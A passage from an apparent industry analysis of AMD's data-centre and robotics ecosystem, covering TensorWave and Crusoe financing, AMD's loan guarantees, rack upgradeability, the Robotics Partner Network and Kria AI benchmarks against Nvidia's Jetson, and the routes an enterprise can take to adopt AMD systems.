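Some reports confused the investment with a sale. Mujtaba's headline, *AMD's Instinct MI355X Snags a $350 Million Customer*, presented the amount raised in the funding round as the value of a customer, although AMD supplied part of the money. According to Tatarchuk, much of the funding was to go towards reserving data-centre capacity.

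Critics call such arrangements circular. If AMD invests $100 million in TensorWave, and TensorWave spends all of it on AMD's GPUs, AMD reports $100 million in sales but has received no outside money. In effect, it has exchanged GPUs for shares. If nobody rents the GPUs, the shares lose their value and AMD has received little for its GPUs. But if other investors and lenders add $400 million and TensorWave spends the full $500 million on GPUs, four fifths of the sale is outside money. The strength of the criticism therefore depends on AMD's share of the funding, which the announcements don't give for either round.

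The defence of AMD's investment is that AMD was a latecomer, and customers were reluctant to try its GPUs without a working cluster to test them on. General clouds had little reason to take the risk first. By funding TensorWave, AMD got such a cluster and a partner that found faults in ROCm. Magnetar, which sells no chips, invested on its own account, so AMD didn't set the price alone. The investors in the June round together received about 23% of the company ($350 million ÷ $1.55 billion), which suggests that AMD doesn't control TensorWave, although AMD also holds shares it acquired earlier. Nvidia has likewise invested in clouds that buy its GPUs, such as CoreWeave.

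This defence is fairly convincing for the investments so far, which are small for AMD. It is weaker for guarantees, because they can cover much larger sums and cost nothing until a tenant stops paying. Besides supporting Fermi, AMD has made a similar promise to Core Scientific, a data-centre company that used to mainly mine cryptocurrency. The Next Web's *Core Scientific pivots to AMD with 2.5GW AI data-centre pact* reports that AMD will provide credit support if any of the neoclouds that rent 152 megawatts there default. If demand for AMD's GPUs fell, AMD could lose sales, the value of its shares in neoclouds and the money it had guaranteed at the same time.

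AMD also has financial ties to TensorWave's largest customer, OpenAI. According to Nexithon Technologies, OpenAI can buy up to 160 million AMD shares for one cent each, in stages that depend on GPU deliveries and AMD's share price. If the 457 megawatts count towards those deliveries, renting from TensorWave, which AMD partly owns, will help OpenAI qualify for the shares. Converge Digest reports that AMD has also agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which supports NAND Research's account over CRN's.

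Rent paid by smaller customers would be better evidence of independent demand. PCWPlus' *Az AMD 350 milliós AI-megrendeléssel üzenne az Nvidiának*, a Hungarian report from June, names two: Fireworks AI, which runs open models for other companies, and Luma AI, which makes video models. AMD has also invested in both, but they have raised most of their money from other investors and could have rented Nvidia GPUs instead.

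## Crusoe: a cloud that buys from several chipmakers

Crusoe's cloud rents out both Nvidia and AMD GPUs, so unlike TensorWave it can place its next order with whichever maker offers the better deal. The company also secures electricity and builds data centres for other firms.

### Power, buildings and a cloud

Crusoe began in 2018 by mining cryptocurrency with gas that oil producers would otherwise have burned off, according to HedgeCo's *Crusoe Raised Over $3 Billion at a Roughly $30 Billion Valuation* (2026). It has since sold the mining business. When it raised money in October 2025, Crusoe (2025) reported a "power pipeline" of more than 45 gigawatts. Its signed data-centre contracts totalled 4.9 gigawatts the following June, according to ServerNews' *Crusoe набрала контрактов почти на 5 ГВт ИИ ЦОД* (2026). Customers had therefore committed to only about a tenth of that pipeline. Work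 on a 1.8-gigawatt campus in Wyoming had stopped at the customer's request.

Crusoe's best-known site is in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI says it trained its Astra model. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, expects the site to reach about 2.1 gigawatts once Crusoe adds a 900-megawatt campus for Microsoft with its own power plant. Crusoe is also building much smaller data centres called Spark. *Crusoe raises $3.9bn at a $30.9bn valuation* (Dina, 2026) reported that Crusoe makes these in its own factories and trucks them to places with spare power. Chief executive Chase Lochmiller said that serving a model to users doesn't require a campus the size of Abilene.

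When Crusoe provides a building for a company like Microsoft, the tenant usually chooses the chips, and Crusoe earns money from the building and power. In its own cloud, Crusoe has to pay for the GPUs and find customers to rent them, so its choice of chipmaker matters most there. Its largest known cloud customer is the trading firm Jane Street, which has a five-year contract worth about $13 billion.

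Two of Crusoe's suppliers are also its shareholders. Nvidia invested in both the 2025 and 2026 funding rounds, and Supermicro invested in 2025. Supermicro's investment is a reason to discount Crusoe's praise for it, though neither supplier's stake prevents Crusoe from buying elsewhere. SemiAnalysis, which rated Crusoe "Gold" in its cloud ranking in 2025, became an investor in 2026.

### Standardising on outcomes

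Umair Piracha, who runs sourcing at Crusoe, told SiliconANGLE that the company aims to "standardize on outcomes while maintaining the freedom of choice." For example, a cloud provider could set targets for cost per million tokens, maximum wait and hours of downtime, then buy any hardware that meets them. Crusoe already advertises 99.98% uptime, which allows less than two hours of downtime a year, whichever chip is used.

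Buying from several chipmakers works best when Crusoe runs the model itself. The customer sends text and sees only the answer, its speed and its price, so Crusoe can move the model from Nvidia to AMD GPUs once it has tested the software. It works less well when a customer rents the GPUs directly to run its own code. That code may contain kernels written for CUDA, and the contract may fix the choice of GPU for years.

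A mixed fleet also has drawbacks. Crusoe needs spare parts and engineers for both makers' systems, and it can't easily combine idle GPUs from the two makers on one job. Suppose it has 600 idle GPUs from each maker and a customer wants 1,000 for a training run. A cloud with 1,200 idle GPUs of one type could accept the job, but Crusoe probably couldn't, because training software rarely runs well across both makers' chips at once.

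In return, Crusoe has the bargaining power and protection against delays that TensorWave gives up by buying only from AMD. The protection probably mattered more than the bargaining power in 2026, when both chipmakers had long lead times and little reason to cut prices.

### Which parts can be swapped

Piracha also praised Supermicro's systems as "upgradeable" and said, "We can swap things out; we can swap compute out." He may have meant CPUs, GPUs or whole servers, and how upgradeable the systems are depends on which he meant.

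In an ordinary eight-GPU server, technicians can replace the drives, memory modules, network cards and power supplies. They can also replace the CPU with another that fits the same socket. Fifth-generation EPYC chips fit the fourth-generation socket, but Venice needs a new socket and therefore a new circuit board.

GPUs are harder to upgrade. Eight MI355X modules sit on one board that also carries the links between them. A technician can replace a failed module with another MI355X, but moving to a newer model generally means replacing the board and all eight GPUs. AMD has kept the same board format since the MI300X, which makes upgrades easier, but the maximum power per GPU has risen from 750 to 1,400 watts. A server built for eight MI300X GPUs would have to supply and cool another 5.2 kilowatts to run eight MI355X GPUs. Nvidia's eight-GPU boards use a different format, so switching makers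 usually requires a new server.

Servers with GPUs on separate plug-in cards offer much more freedom. In a footnote to its launch release, AMD describes a test of eight MI350P cards in a Dell PowerEdge XE7745 and lists the same Dell model with eight Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 cards, so one server design can evidently hold either maker's GPUs. But the MI350P has 144 GB of memory, half as much as the MI355X. The cards also exchange data over PCIe, at roughly an eighth the speed of the links between MI355X modules.

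Helios is at the other extreme, because AMD designed the frame, power, cooling, cables and switches together for its 72 GPUs. Swapping a faulty tray for an identical one is easy, but newer GPUs could exceed the limits of the rack's other parts. If a future GPU used 3,500 watts instead of 2,500, a full set would add 72 kilowatts to a rack that already needs about 245. If its links were also twice as fast, the owner would have to replace the switches and probably the cables to benefit from the extra speed.

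| Replacement | Server with GPU cards | Eight-GPU MI355X server | Helios rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives and network cards | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they fit the tray |
| A failed GPU | Replace the card | Replace the module | Remove the tray for repair |
| Newer AMD GPUs | Often possible | The whole board, if power and cooling are sufficient | Probably new trays, switches and cables |
| Nvidia GPUs | Often possible | New server | New rack |

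Piracha's argument therefore applies better to the MI355X machines Crusoe has bought than to Helios. Those machines are more flexible, but Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025) wrote in *AMD Advancing AI* that the MI355X "is not a rack scale product" and could not compete with Nvidia's 72-GPU rack for the most advanced models. The fast links that make a rack useful for such models also make it hard to upgrade in pieces.

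Even where a GPU upgrade is possible, it may not save much. Crusoe planned to pay about $31,000 for each MI355X, or $246,000 for eight. If the rest of the server cost $60,000, keeping it would save only about a fifth of the price of a new machine.

The building is a better place to keep the choice of chipmaker open, because it lasts much longer than a GPU. A hall with ample power and liquid cooling could house Nvidia racks now and AMD racks later, or the reverse. Crusoe can plan for this in the halls it builds, but it would have to leave room for the double-width Helios frame.

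### Open Rack Wide and the next Helios racks

Open Rack Wide gives a buyer some of this freedom, because several manufacturers can build to the standard and a data centre can prepare the floor space, power and coolant before choosing among them. But the standard doesn't make every part interchangeable. EconoTimes' *HPE Among First to Ship AMD Helios Racks Globally With Juniper Networking* reported on 2 December that HPE plans to use its own Juniper switch, designed with Broadcom, for the scale-up network. A buyer would need to test whether a Supermicro tray works in HPE's rack.

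AMD plans to follow Helios with Helios 500, which will use the MI500 GPUs due in 2027, and Helios 600, which will use the MI600 GPUs due in 2028. Each will also have a new CPU and new networking, so AMD is changing most of the expensive parts together. AMD did not promise in its launch release that the new trays would fit existing racks.

The successors may also link more GPUs. The title of Chen and colleagues' paper calls the MI500 design "UAL256", which suggests 256 GPUs on one UALink network. If AMD has kept that plan, the cabling for 72 GPUs would be of little use, though the owner might still be able to keep the frame, the coolant pumps or the bus bar. A cloud that cares about upgrades should ask AMD to specify in the purchase contract which parts will carry over. Otherwise, it should expect to keep the old racks running and buy new ones beside them.

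### The purchase of 13,000 GPUs

Crusoe worked with AMD's hardware before the MI355X. AMD's *Scalable AI Infrastructure with Renewable-Aligned Compute* describes Crusoe as one of the first clouds to offer virtualised MI300X GPUs, which let several customers share a machine securely.

The first large purchase followed in June 2025, when Lochmiller told Reuters that Crusoe planned to buy roughly 13,000 MI355X GPUs for about $400 million (Cherney, 2025, *‘Neocloud’ Crusoe to buy $400 million worth of AMD chips*). Crusoe planned to install them that autumn in a single liquid-cooled facility in the United States, for one or more customers. Based on Vik Malyala's estimate of the power these systems need, they would use about 24 to 30 megawatts, less than 2% of the capacity planned for Abilene. AMD is a real second supplier for Crusoe, but this order was a small part of Crusoe's business.

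In February 2026, Babu reported for Reuters that AMD was set to back a $300 million loan for Crusoe to buy and install AMD chips. The story relied on *The Information*, which cited unnamed people with knowledge of the deal. Crusoe declined to comment, and AMD did not immediately respond. Goldman Sachs was the lender, and the chips were going into an Ohio data centre built by the Canadian developer 5C.

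This loan may have paid for part of the 2025 order. The $300 million loan is three quarters of the $400 million order, a share that lenders often finance. But the report didn't name the chip, and the Ohio installation was still under way months after the original autumn date. It would be wrong to add the two sums and credit Crusoe with $700 million in AMD purchases.

### How AMD's lease-back works

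In the reported arrangement, AMD promised to rent its own chips back from Crusoe if Crusoe couldn't find customers. The main steps are:

1. Crusoe borrows from Goldman Sachs, with the GPUs and related equipment as security.
2. It uses the loan, and probably some of its own money, to pay AMD.
3. It rents the GPUs to customers and repays the loan from the income.
4. If customers don't come, AMD rents the GPUs and Crusoe repays the loan from AMD's rent.

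Without AMD's promise, the bank would rely on Crusoe and the resale value of the GPUs for repayment. If Crusoe couldn't repay because it lacked customers, the GPUs would also be hard to sell. AMD's promise gives the bank a much stronger source of repayment, which reportedly brought the interest rate down to about 6%.

To see who would bear a loss, suppose the GPUs and equipment cost $400 million and Crusoe pays $100 million of that itself. It borrows the other $300 million at 6% interest and repays it in four equal annual payments of about $87 million. Power, space and staff cost another $30 million a year, so Crusoe needs about $117 million a year to cover both.

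| Situation | Crusoe | Goldman Sachs | AMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers pay $180 million a year | Keeps $63 million a year | Gets its money back | Pays nothing |
| No customers, AMD pays $117 million a year | Covers its costs, but may not recover its $100 million | Gets its money back | Pays $468 million over four years and can use the GPUs |
| Customers pay only $90 million a year | Is short $27 million a year, unless AMD's promise covers low prices | Gets its money back if Crusoe covers the gap | Depends on the contract |
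| No customers and no promise from AMD | Loses its $100 million and may owe more | Loses whatever it can't recover from Crusoe or the GPUs | Keeps the money from the sale |

In the second case, AMD pays more in rent than it received for the GPUs. It could probably reduce its loss by using them, since SemiAnalysis found that AMD's own programmers were short of GPUs. The third case may be the more likely problem for Crusoe. The promise reportedly applies if Crusoe can't secure customers, which is different from a fall in rents. The public reports don't give the rent AMD would pay, the length of the lease or the exact condition that would trigger it.

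The cheaper loan helps Crusoe even if AMD never pays anything. At 10% interest, the annual payment in this example would be about $95 million, so the lower rate saves $8 million a year. AMD gets a sale that might otherwise have gone to Nvidia or not happened. Unlike its shares in TensorWave, the promise gives AMD no part of the profit if Crusoe does well.

AMD can easily afford one such promise. It had $13.1 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June (AMD, 2026), and in August it raised another $4.75 billion by selling bonds, according to *AMD raises $4.75bn in its biggest ever bond sale* (Stanciuc, 2026). The total of its promises matters more. OpenCapital, a financial data site, lists AMD guarantees of up to $4.1 billion for the first quarter of 2026 but doesn't name the beneficiaries. That maximum is about a third of the cash and short-term investments AMD held at the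 time.

By late June, AMD had also signed data-centre leases that had not yet begun and that require $4.5 billion in future payments. Leases it signed after that date add $9.5 billion. In its quarterly report, AMD says it expects to use its cloud capacity itself or assign it to others. It doesn't connect any of this to Crusoe, but it is clearly taking on more of the cost of securing data-centre space for its GPUs.

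*Spotlight on Levered Chip Financing Heightens* (Sirois, 2026) contrasted Nvidia's guarantees with AMD's "no disclosed financing". The $4.1 billion figure contradicts this, although Nvidia's exposure is far larger. Sirois put Nvidia's partner guarantees at up to $108.5 billion, about 113% of its sales in the quarter to July. AMD's guarantees in the first quarter were about 40% of its sales for that period. Nvidia also protects lenders to some neocloud projects by promising them a minimum income from the projects, much as AMD's lease-back does.

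### Crusoe and Helios

Crusoe doesn't appear to have announced an order for Helios by early December 2026. AMD's launch release didn't list Crusoe as a customer, but the list ended with "and others", so an undisclosed order is possible.

The Ohio loan is much more likely to pay for MI355X GPUs than for the MI450 series, the family used in Helios. 3DTested guessed that it would pay for MI450 GPUs, but Crusoe was already installing the chips in February, months before Helios entered production.

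OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta, all Crusoe customers, could also install their own Helios racks in buildings that Crusoe built. AMD named all three as Helios customers, but none appears to have announced such a plan. Those racks wouldn't be among the machines that Crusoe's cloud rents out.

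## AMD's Robotics Partner Network

AMD opened the Robotics Partner Network at Advancing AI 2026 for companies that build robots or supply parts and software for them. The other partners in this report, Supermicro, VAST Data, TensorWave and Crusoe, work with AMD's chips in data centres.

### The problem of untested combinations

A warehouse robot might have cameras from one company, motors from another and an AI model from a third. Other firms may supply the simulator in which the model is trained or help show that the robot is safe. Parts that work well alone can still cause problems when combined. A camera may need a version of the operating system that the motor controller doesn't support, or a new AI model may keep the processor so busy that commands reach the wheels late.

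Amey Deosthali of AMD said in the network's launch announcement that the pieces of a robotics system too often come from "disconnected vendors with little validation between them" (AMD, 2026). AMD wants suppliers to build and test on the same AMD hardware and shared software. The most important part of that software is ROS 2, an open-source framework that the programs in a robot use to exchange messages.

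A common platform saves a lot of testing. If 24 companies each supply one product, testing every pair takes 276 tests (24 × 23 ÷ 2), but testing each product against the same platform takes 24.

### Who joined

Fierce Sensors' *AMD goes big on robots, physical AI with X100 SoC* (2026) reported that the network had 30 companies at launch. A week later, Nota AI (2026), a Korean member that compresses AI models, counted 24 in AMD's online directory. Some members may not have been listed yet, or the figure of 30 may include the industry bodies that AMD showed on the keynote screen.

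| Role | Members | What they contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Analog Devices, SICK, Voyant Photonics | Parts that measure motion and distance |
| Integration | Bosch Rexroth, World Wide Technology, MulticoreWare, Makarena | Combining parts into a working system |
| AI models | Nota AI | Making models small and fast enough for a robot |
| Simulation | Digital Twin Consortium | Shared methods for virtual copies of robots and their surroundings |

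Some members fill several gaps. For example, according to Analog Devices' *Beyond TOPS*, the company supplies motion sensors, depth processing, electrically isolated connections to the motors, and links that carry several camera feeds over one cable.

AMD also named robot makers that use its chips or work with it, including ABB, Universal Robots and Foundation Future Industries, but that doesn't make them members of the network. Bosch Rexroth, the automation division of Bosch, is both a member and one of the companies AMD named.

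Members can also work with AMD's competitors. In May Nota AI demonstrated a robot arm on a Qualcomm board, and it spoke at an Nvidia event for robotics partners in Asia. Membership therefore shows that these companies want their products to run on AMD hardware, but not that they prefer it.

### Four tiers

Membership is free at every tier. Any qualified robotics company can register, often within days, but the three higher tiers require a sponsor at AMD. Companies move up by publishing products that they have validated on AMD hardware. AMD's programme page suggests that the main benefits start at these levels:

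| Tier | Main benefits |
|---|---|
| Registered | Training materials and support forums |
| Silver | Listings in AMD's directory and product catalogue, and simulation resources when there is space |
| Gold | More technical documentation, priority for simulation, joint marketing and sales support |
| Platinum | A dedicated marketing manager, joint business planning and, for hardware makers only, marketing money |

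Many of the benefits above the first tier help members sell their products. A small sensor company may value these benefits highly, since a listing shows its product to robot makers it could not easily reach alone. Higher tiers also give members access to AMD's engineers for problems that are too hard for the forums. Membership mostly requires staff time for tests and documentation.

Every member must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Chipmakers commonly ask for one before they share plans for unreleased products, and AMD offers early access to hardware at the higher tiers. Because of this requirement, AMD's frequent description of the network as "open" fits the software and technical standards better than the programme itself. Robot makers may want to ask suppliers whether they are free to share their full test results.

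### What "validated" covers

AMD calls a product validated if it has passed defined interoperability and performance tests on an agreed AMD configuration and has the documentation needed to support it. The tests can cover whether the hardware starts properly, whether its drivers and ROS 2 software work, and how fast it runs. For circuit boards, they can also cover heat and power. AMD doesn't specify how much of the testing it does and how much the partner does.

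A validation result may not hold if the agreed configuration changes. For example, if a company validates its camera with one version of ROS 2 and the robot maker later installs another, the camera may stop working. AMD makes partners responsible for testing their products against updates.

Testing products separately also can't catch every conflict between them. Suppose a vision program needs 10 processor cores and a route planner needs 8. Each passes on its own on a 16-core chip, but together they need 18, so one will run late. Validation should still leave robot makers fewer faults to find, because it removes many of the simpler ones.

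AMD does not certify the robot. The companies that build and sell it must obtain any legal approvals and prepare the safety case, a documented, evidence-based argument that a machine is safe enough for a particular use. A robot with a validated camera can still be dangerous if its arm moves too fast for the space where people work.

AMD words its marketing less carefully than its programme rules. Its catalogue page describes partners' products as "validated for deployment" and tested for "real-world readiness". A buyer who reads only that page could easily think AMD has approved the finished machine.

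### The Kria AI module and developer platform

AMD wants members to start with Kria AI, a small computer that serves as the robot's "brain". Its main chip is the Ryzen AI Embedded X100, which combines a CPU, a GPU and a neural processing unit (NPU), a low-power circuit for running AI models. According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD's new X100 chip lineup puts embedded Ryzen AI 'Strix Halo' chips*, the three versions closely match AMD's existing Strix Halo chips for PCs, but AMD has adapted them to run day and night. The X199 has 16 CPU cores, the X188 has 12 and the X168 has 8.

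AMD offers two main products based on the chip. The Kria AI module is a circuit board with the processor on it. Hardware partners will make the module, and robot companies can build it into their machines. The developer platform adds a cooled case and a carrier card, a second board with the sockets for cameras, networks and motors. AMD lists the platform with 64 or 128 GB of memory, two four-way camera connectors, and two network ports for EtherCAT, an industrial standard for sending commands to motors at precise times.

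The carrier card has its own FPGA, which collects signals from the sensors. In SiliconANGLE's *Physical AI computing aims to reshape robotics* (2026), AMD's Kirk Saban said developers can reprogram it for different sensors and cameras instead of ordering a custom chip. Peddie reports in *AMD builds physical AI around balanced compute* that AMD plans to publish the carrier card's circuit diagrams, parts list and FPGA design. A robot maker could then copy the card and leave out the sockets it doesn't need.

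AMD expects customers to use Kria AI alongside its earlier Kria modules rather than as a replacement, according to TECH+'s report from a company briefing in Tokyo, *AMDが描くフィジカルAI戦略、Ryzen EmbeddedとFPGAで実現するAI処理とリアルタイム制御* (2026). *人形机器人全身的算力，都被AMD承包了* (ZeR0, 2026) describes how AMD would divide a humanoid robot's computing among its products. Kria AI would handle high-level reasoning, a Versal chip would move data through the "spine", and Zynq chips would control the joints.

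### Perception, reasoning and control on one chip

Suppose a person tells a robot to put a box on a shelf. The FPGA receives the camera images and passes them to the main chip. The NPU can identify what is in view, such as a person standing nearby. The GPU runs a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which computes how the robot should move from the images and the instruction. The CPU turns that plan into a rapid series of motor commands.

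These jobs run at very different speeds. AMD claims more than 8,000 control decisions a second, or less than 125 microseconds each. HotHardware's *AMD Challenges Intel and NVIDIA* reports AMD's other times as under 0.4 milliseconds to classify an image and under 92 milliseconds for the VLA model. At those rates, the CPU can send about 736 motor commands while the GPU works out one new plan.

An arm moving at one metre per second covers 9.2 centimetres in 92 milliseconds, far enough to hit something, but only an eighth of a millimetre in 125 microseconds. The fast loop lets the arm correct its position and speed many times before the next plan arrives.

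A "decision" in this loop is a small calculation without AI reasoning, such as how much current to send to a motor. AMD got the figure by running a Bosch Rexroth controller on an X100. The VLA time comes from embedL's separate test of a model called Pi0.5. AMD writes that the chip does both "simultaneously", but its footnote doesn't mention a test that ran both programs at once. HotHardware reports a control time "as low as" 125 microseconds. Engineers also need to know the longest delay, because a controller that usually responds in 125 microseconds but sometimes takes 20 milliseconds could make the robot jerk.

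A single chip's main advantage is shared memory. The CPU, GPU and NPU can all read the same camera image, so the robot doesn't lose time copying it between separate memories. Salil Raje, who runs AMD's embedded business, told Peddie that customers often add a larger CPU to a GPU-based robot computer because they need more general-purpose computing power. One chip could eliminate the need for a second board and its connections.

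The drawback is that the processors also share the memory's bandwidth of 273 GB/s. A model with 31 billion parameters takes up about 15.5 GB at 4-bit precision. If it uses all of them for every token, the chip can produce at most about 18 tokens a second (273 ÷ 15.5), and at that rate reading the model uses all the bandwidth. A 50-token answer would take nearly three seconds, during which the control program also needs data. Testing AMD's claim that one chip can do everything therefore requires running all the programs together.

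### The comparisons with Nvidia's Jetson T5000

The Jetson T5000 is the module in Nvidia's Jetson Thor robot computer. The Robot Report lists the T5000 with the same maximum memory as AMD gives for the X199 and almost the same memory speed, but the two have different strengths.

| | AMD X199 | Nvidia Jetson T5000 |
|---|---|---|
| CPU | 16 cores, 32 threads | 14 cores, 14 threads |
| Memory | Up to 128 GB at 273 GB/s | 128 GB at about 273 GB/s |
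| Peak GPU arithmetic | 60 teraFLOPS at 16-bit | 2,070 teraFLOPS at 4-bit |
| Specified continuous operation | Up to 10 years | 5 years |

The arithmetic figures use different precisions, so the gap is much smaller than it looks. Chips usually double their peak speed each time the precision halves, and Nvidia's headline figures often include another doubling for skipping zeros. Dividing Nvidia's 2,070 teraFLOPS by eight to adjust for both leaves about 259, still more than four times AMD's figure. Nvidia has a large lead in raw AI computing, while AMD has the stronger CPU.

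AMD's most useful evidence for its CPU comes from the OpenNav Robotics Workload Benchmark, which simulates a driverless forklift moving pallets around a warehouse. In *[Nav2] Open Navigation's Robotics Workload Benchmark Release*, Macenski writes that the forklift processes nine streams of sensor data in a building of 180,000 square feet (about 16,700 square metres). It must continuously track its position, plan its route and steer while a 31-billion-parameter model scans for hazards.

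AMD's *From Benchmarks to Behavior* (2026) reports that the AMD system had up to 3.4 times better "real-time reliability" than the T5000 in this test, based on how often each system missed a control-loop deadline over ten missions. The AMD system also had up to 1.6 times as much free CPU capacity and answered more of the hazard model's queries.

The test is well designed because it runs everything at once, as a robot must, and Open Navigation has published the code so anyone can repeat it. But AMD commissioned the benchmark and chose which results to advertise. The 3.4 figure is also a ratio, so its importance depends on how often deadlines were missed. It could describe a fall from 34 in a million to 10, which would hardly matter, or from 34 in a hundred to 10, which would matter a great deal.

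Open Navigation ran the benchmark on a GMKtec mini PC with a Ryzen AI Max+ 395, set to the X199's speeds, rather than on an X100. The two chips have nearly the same design, so the PC is a reasonable substitute for measuring speed, but it is little help in predicting how the module will perform in a hot, cramped robot. The PC's processor had a power limit of 120 watts, and running at that limit for an eight-hour shift would use almost one kilowatt-hour of battery energy. AMD used limits of 45 or 55 watts for other comparisons of the same chip, so a buyer can't assume that one robot will achieve all the advertised results at once.

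AMD's other comparisons are weaker:

| Claim for the X100 | Compared with | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2.3 times as many AI agents at once | Jetson T5000 | A model by the company mimik, which AMD commissioned |
| 1.3 times the speed on VLA models | Jetson AGX Orin, the generation before Thor | AMD's own test on a stand-in processor |
| Up to 3 times the peak 32-bit arithmetic | Jetson T5000 | Theoretical maximum |

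For the first claim, mimik calculated whether each device would have enough spare CPU, GPU and memory for 455 possible combinations of work. AMD's *Setting a New Standard for the Robot Brain* reports a maximum of 234 agents, which implies about 102 for the T5000. These figures are calculated from spare capacity, so they can't show whether 234 agents would respond in time.

The VLA comparison is more revealing because AMD left out the T5000. According to The Robot Report, Thor has 7.5 times the AI computing power of Orin, while AMD beat Orin by only 30%. Thor therefore probably runs many VLA models faster than the X100, although the gap will be smaller for models that spend most of their time reading memory. The 32-bit comparison is also weak evidence for AMD, since developers usually run such models at 16 bits or fewer.

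A company whose forklift already runs short of CPU time has good reason to try AMD, but one that wants the lowest possible latency from a large VLA model should probably start with Nvidia.

AMD specifies a temperature range of -40°C to 105°C for some industrial versions of the X100 and contrasts this with -25°C to 80°C for Nvidia's T5000. AMD's range is for the silicon inside the chip, while Nvidia's appears to be for the metal plate that carries heat away from the module, which is cooler than the silicon. AMD's advantage at the hot end is therefore smaller than 25 degrees. AMD also specifies a longer life, which is a simpler advantage for a factory that expects to keep its robots for a decade.

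### The figure of 75% of CUDA code

Many robot developers have written their programs in Nvidia's CUDA. AMD's HIPIFY tool converts these programs to HIP, a similar language that runs on AMD's GPUs through ROCm. AMD claimed in its Kria AI announcement that developers can keep 75% of their CUDA code on average (AMD, 2026).

The figure comes from 15 sample programs with 1,199 lines, or about 80 each. AMD tested three groups of five and kept 83% of the code in basic programs, 71% in heavier calculations and 72% in AI operations, for an average of 75%. The samples are relevant to robots because they include common tasks such as blurring an image and multiplying matrices. But a robot's full software can have hundreds of thousands of lines and often depends on Nvidia's own libraries, some of which may have no AMD equivalent.

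The percentage also doesn't measure how much work moving to AMD would take. HIPIFY can change many lines automatically, such as by replacing an Nvidia command's name with AMD's. These lines count as lost, though converting them takes the developer almost no work. As with ScalarLM, code that needs no changes may still run slowly on an AMD chip. A company could learn more by converting one of its own programs and recording how many hours its engineers need to make it run fast enough.

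### Training and simulation in the data centre

The network also includes AMD's data-centre chips, because a robot's own computer is much too small to train a large VLA model. A robot company would typically collect recordings of people or robots doing a task, train a model on them with many GPUs, and test it on simulated robots. It would then compress the model and load it onto its real robots. New recordings from the robots can go into the next round of training.

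Simulation saves time because many virtual robots can practise at once. If a forklift mission takes ten minutes, 1,000 virtual forklifts can complete 1,000 missions in that time, while a single real forklift would need about a week of nonstop work. The virtual robots can also crash without hurting anyone. The main weakness is that a model can learn habits that work only in the simulator, for example if the virtual floor is less slippery than the real one.

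A digital twin is a precise simulation of a particular machine or building. In the Digital Twin Consortium's *DTC Joins the AMD Robotics Partner Network*, the group's chief technology officer, Dan Isaacs, said a robot "is only as capable as the twin it trains and validates against". AMD's digital twin offer was less complete than its hardware. AMD's programme page listed training environments and digital twins for makers of sensors and other parts as "coming soon".

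Compression at the end of this process can help a robot respond faster. In Nota AI's Qualcomm demonstration, the VLA model initially took 505 milliseconds to produce a movement. Nota AI cut that to 310 milliseconds by changing only the part that generates the motion, and the success rate stayed within one percentage point of the original. Other members could do the same for AMD's chips, but this result doesn't show how fast the model would run on an X100.

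AMD hopes that companies that put its chips in robots will also train on its Instinct GPUs, but they don't have to. The network accepts any model, so a company can train on Nvidia GPUs and run the result on Kria AI, or train on AMD GPUs and run the result on Nvidia hardware. AMD's own VLA test included GR00T N1.5, an Nvidia model. This openness makes it easier for robot companies to try Kria AI, but it also means sales of robot chips may bring AMD few orders for systems such as Helios.

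### Nvidia's head start

Nvidia offers a similar range of products. It has sold Jetson computers for more than a decade and also provides the Isaac tools for simulating and programming robots, the GR00T models, and data-centre GPUs for training. Its partners include makers of boards, sensors and complete robots. Isaac also works with ROS 2, so supporting that framework doesn't distinguish AMD from Nvidia.

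AMD differs more from Nvidia in how much it leaves to other companies. Several manufacturers can build Kria AI modules, which follow the open industry format COM-HPC, whereas Jetson modules come from Nvidia. ROCm is open source, while much of CUDA is not. A robot maker could therefore switch board suppliers or fix software faults itself. It would still depend on AMD for the X100, so AMD's promise of no "vendor lock-in" is only partly true.

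Nvidia's greatest advantage is probably the work developers have already done on its platform. Peddie finds AMD's hardware argument credible but expects software and persuading developers to switch to be harder. A team with a working robot has little reason to replace its computer unless it needs a more powerful CPU, a longer-lasting computer or a lower price. AMD should win new projects more easily, especially if the partner network reduces the early testing they need.

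Some companies already prefer AMD. Sankeet Pathak, chief executive of Foundation Future Industries, praised the X100 in the company's Phantom MK-2 robot in a statement quoted by Fierce Sensors. He cited three times faster training, and inference on the CPU that was 2.5 times faster than with Nvidia's products. Neither figure came with test conditions, but choosing the chip for an actual robot is stronger evidence of adoption than being listed as a partner.

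### Availability by December 2026

AMD announced the X100 in January, and CNX Software's *AMD launches Ryzen AI Embedded P100 and X100 processors* (2026) reported that it planned to send samples in the first half of the year. ZeR0 dates the first samples to June. By the July event, early customers could get the developer platform, and AMD expected to make the chip, module and platform generally available in the fourth quarter.

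AMD doesn't appear to have announced that general release by early December, though the quarter had several weeks left. It also doesn't appear to have published a new member count for the network since the summer, or a list of robots that use validated parts.

AMD's July announcement also didn't give a price for Kria AI, which was the first thing readers asked about under Macenski's post. One wrote that Nvidia had just raised its Jetson prices by 50 to 100%. If that is right, AMD has room to charge less than Nvidia, but Kria AI needs up to 128 GB of memory at a time when memory is scarce and expensive.

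## How an enterprise can adopt AMD systems

A company that wants to run AI on AMD's GPUs can add MI350P cards to ordinary servers, buy a server with eight MI355X modules, buy a Helios rack, or rent GPUs. The choice often depends on the power available in the building, because most enterprise data centres provide 30 kilowatts per rack or less.

| Route | Power and cooling | Staff | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
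| MI350P cards | 450 or 600 watts per card, air | The existing server team, plus someone who can run model software | One server, with as few cards as needed |
| Eight-GPU MI355X server | About 15 to 19 kilowatts, usually liquid | The same, plus people who can maintain the cooling | Eight GPUs at a time |
| Helios rack | About 245 to 275 kilowatts, liquid | A data-centre team and a support contract with the rack builder | 72 GPUs and a suitable building |
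| Renting | None on site | People who can run model software | From hours to several years |

### What each route involves

The MI350P is a plug-in card with roughly half the hardware of an MI350X, the air-cooled counterpart of the MI355X. According to ServeTheHome's *AMD Intros Instinct MI350P Accelerator*, 600 watts is the most the card standard allows, and the 450-watt mode is somewhat slower but suits servers that can't support 600 watts per card. Eight cards use 4.8 kilowatts at full power, so a 30-kilowatt rack could hold about four eight-card servers, including their CPUs and fans. Dell and HPE sell servers that take eight cards, and Supermicro has air-cooled models that take ten.

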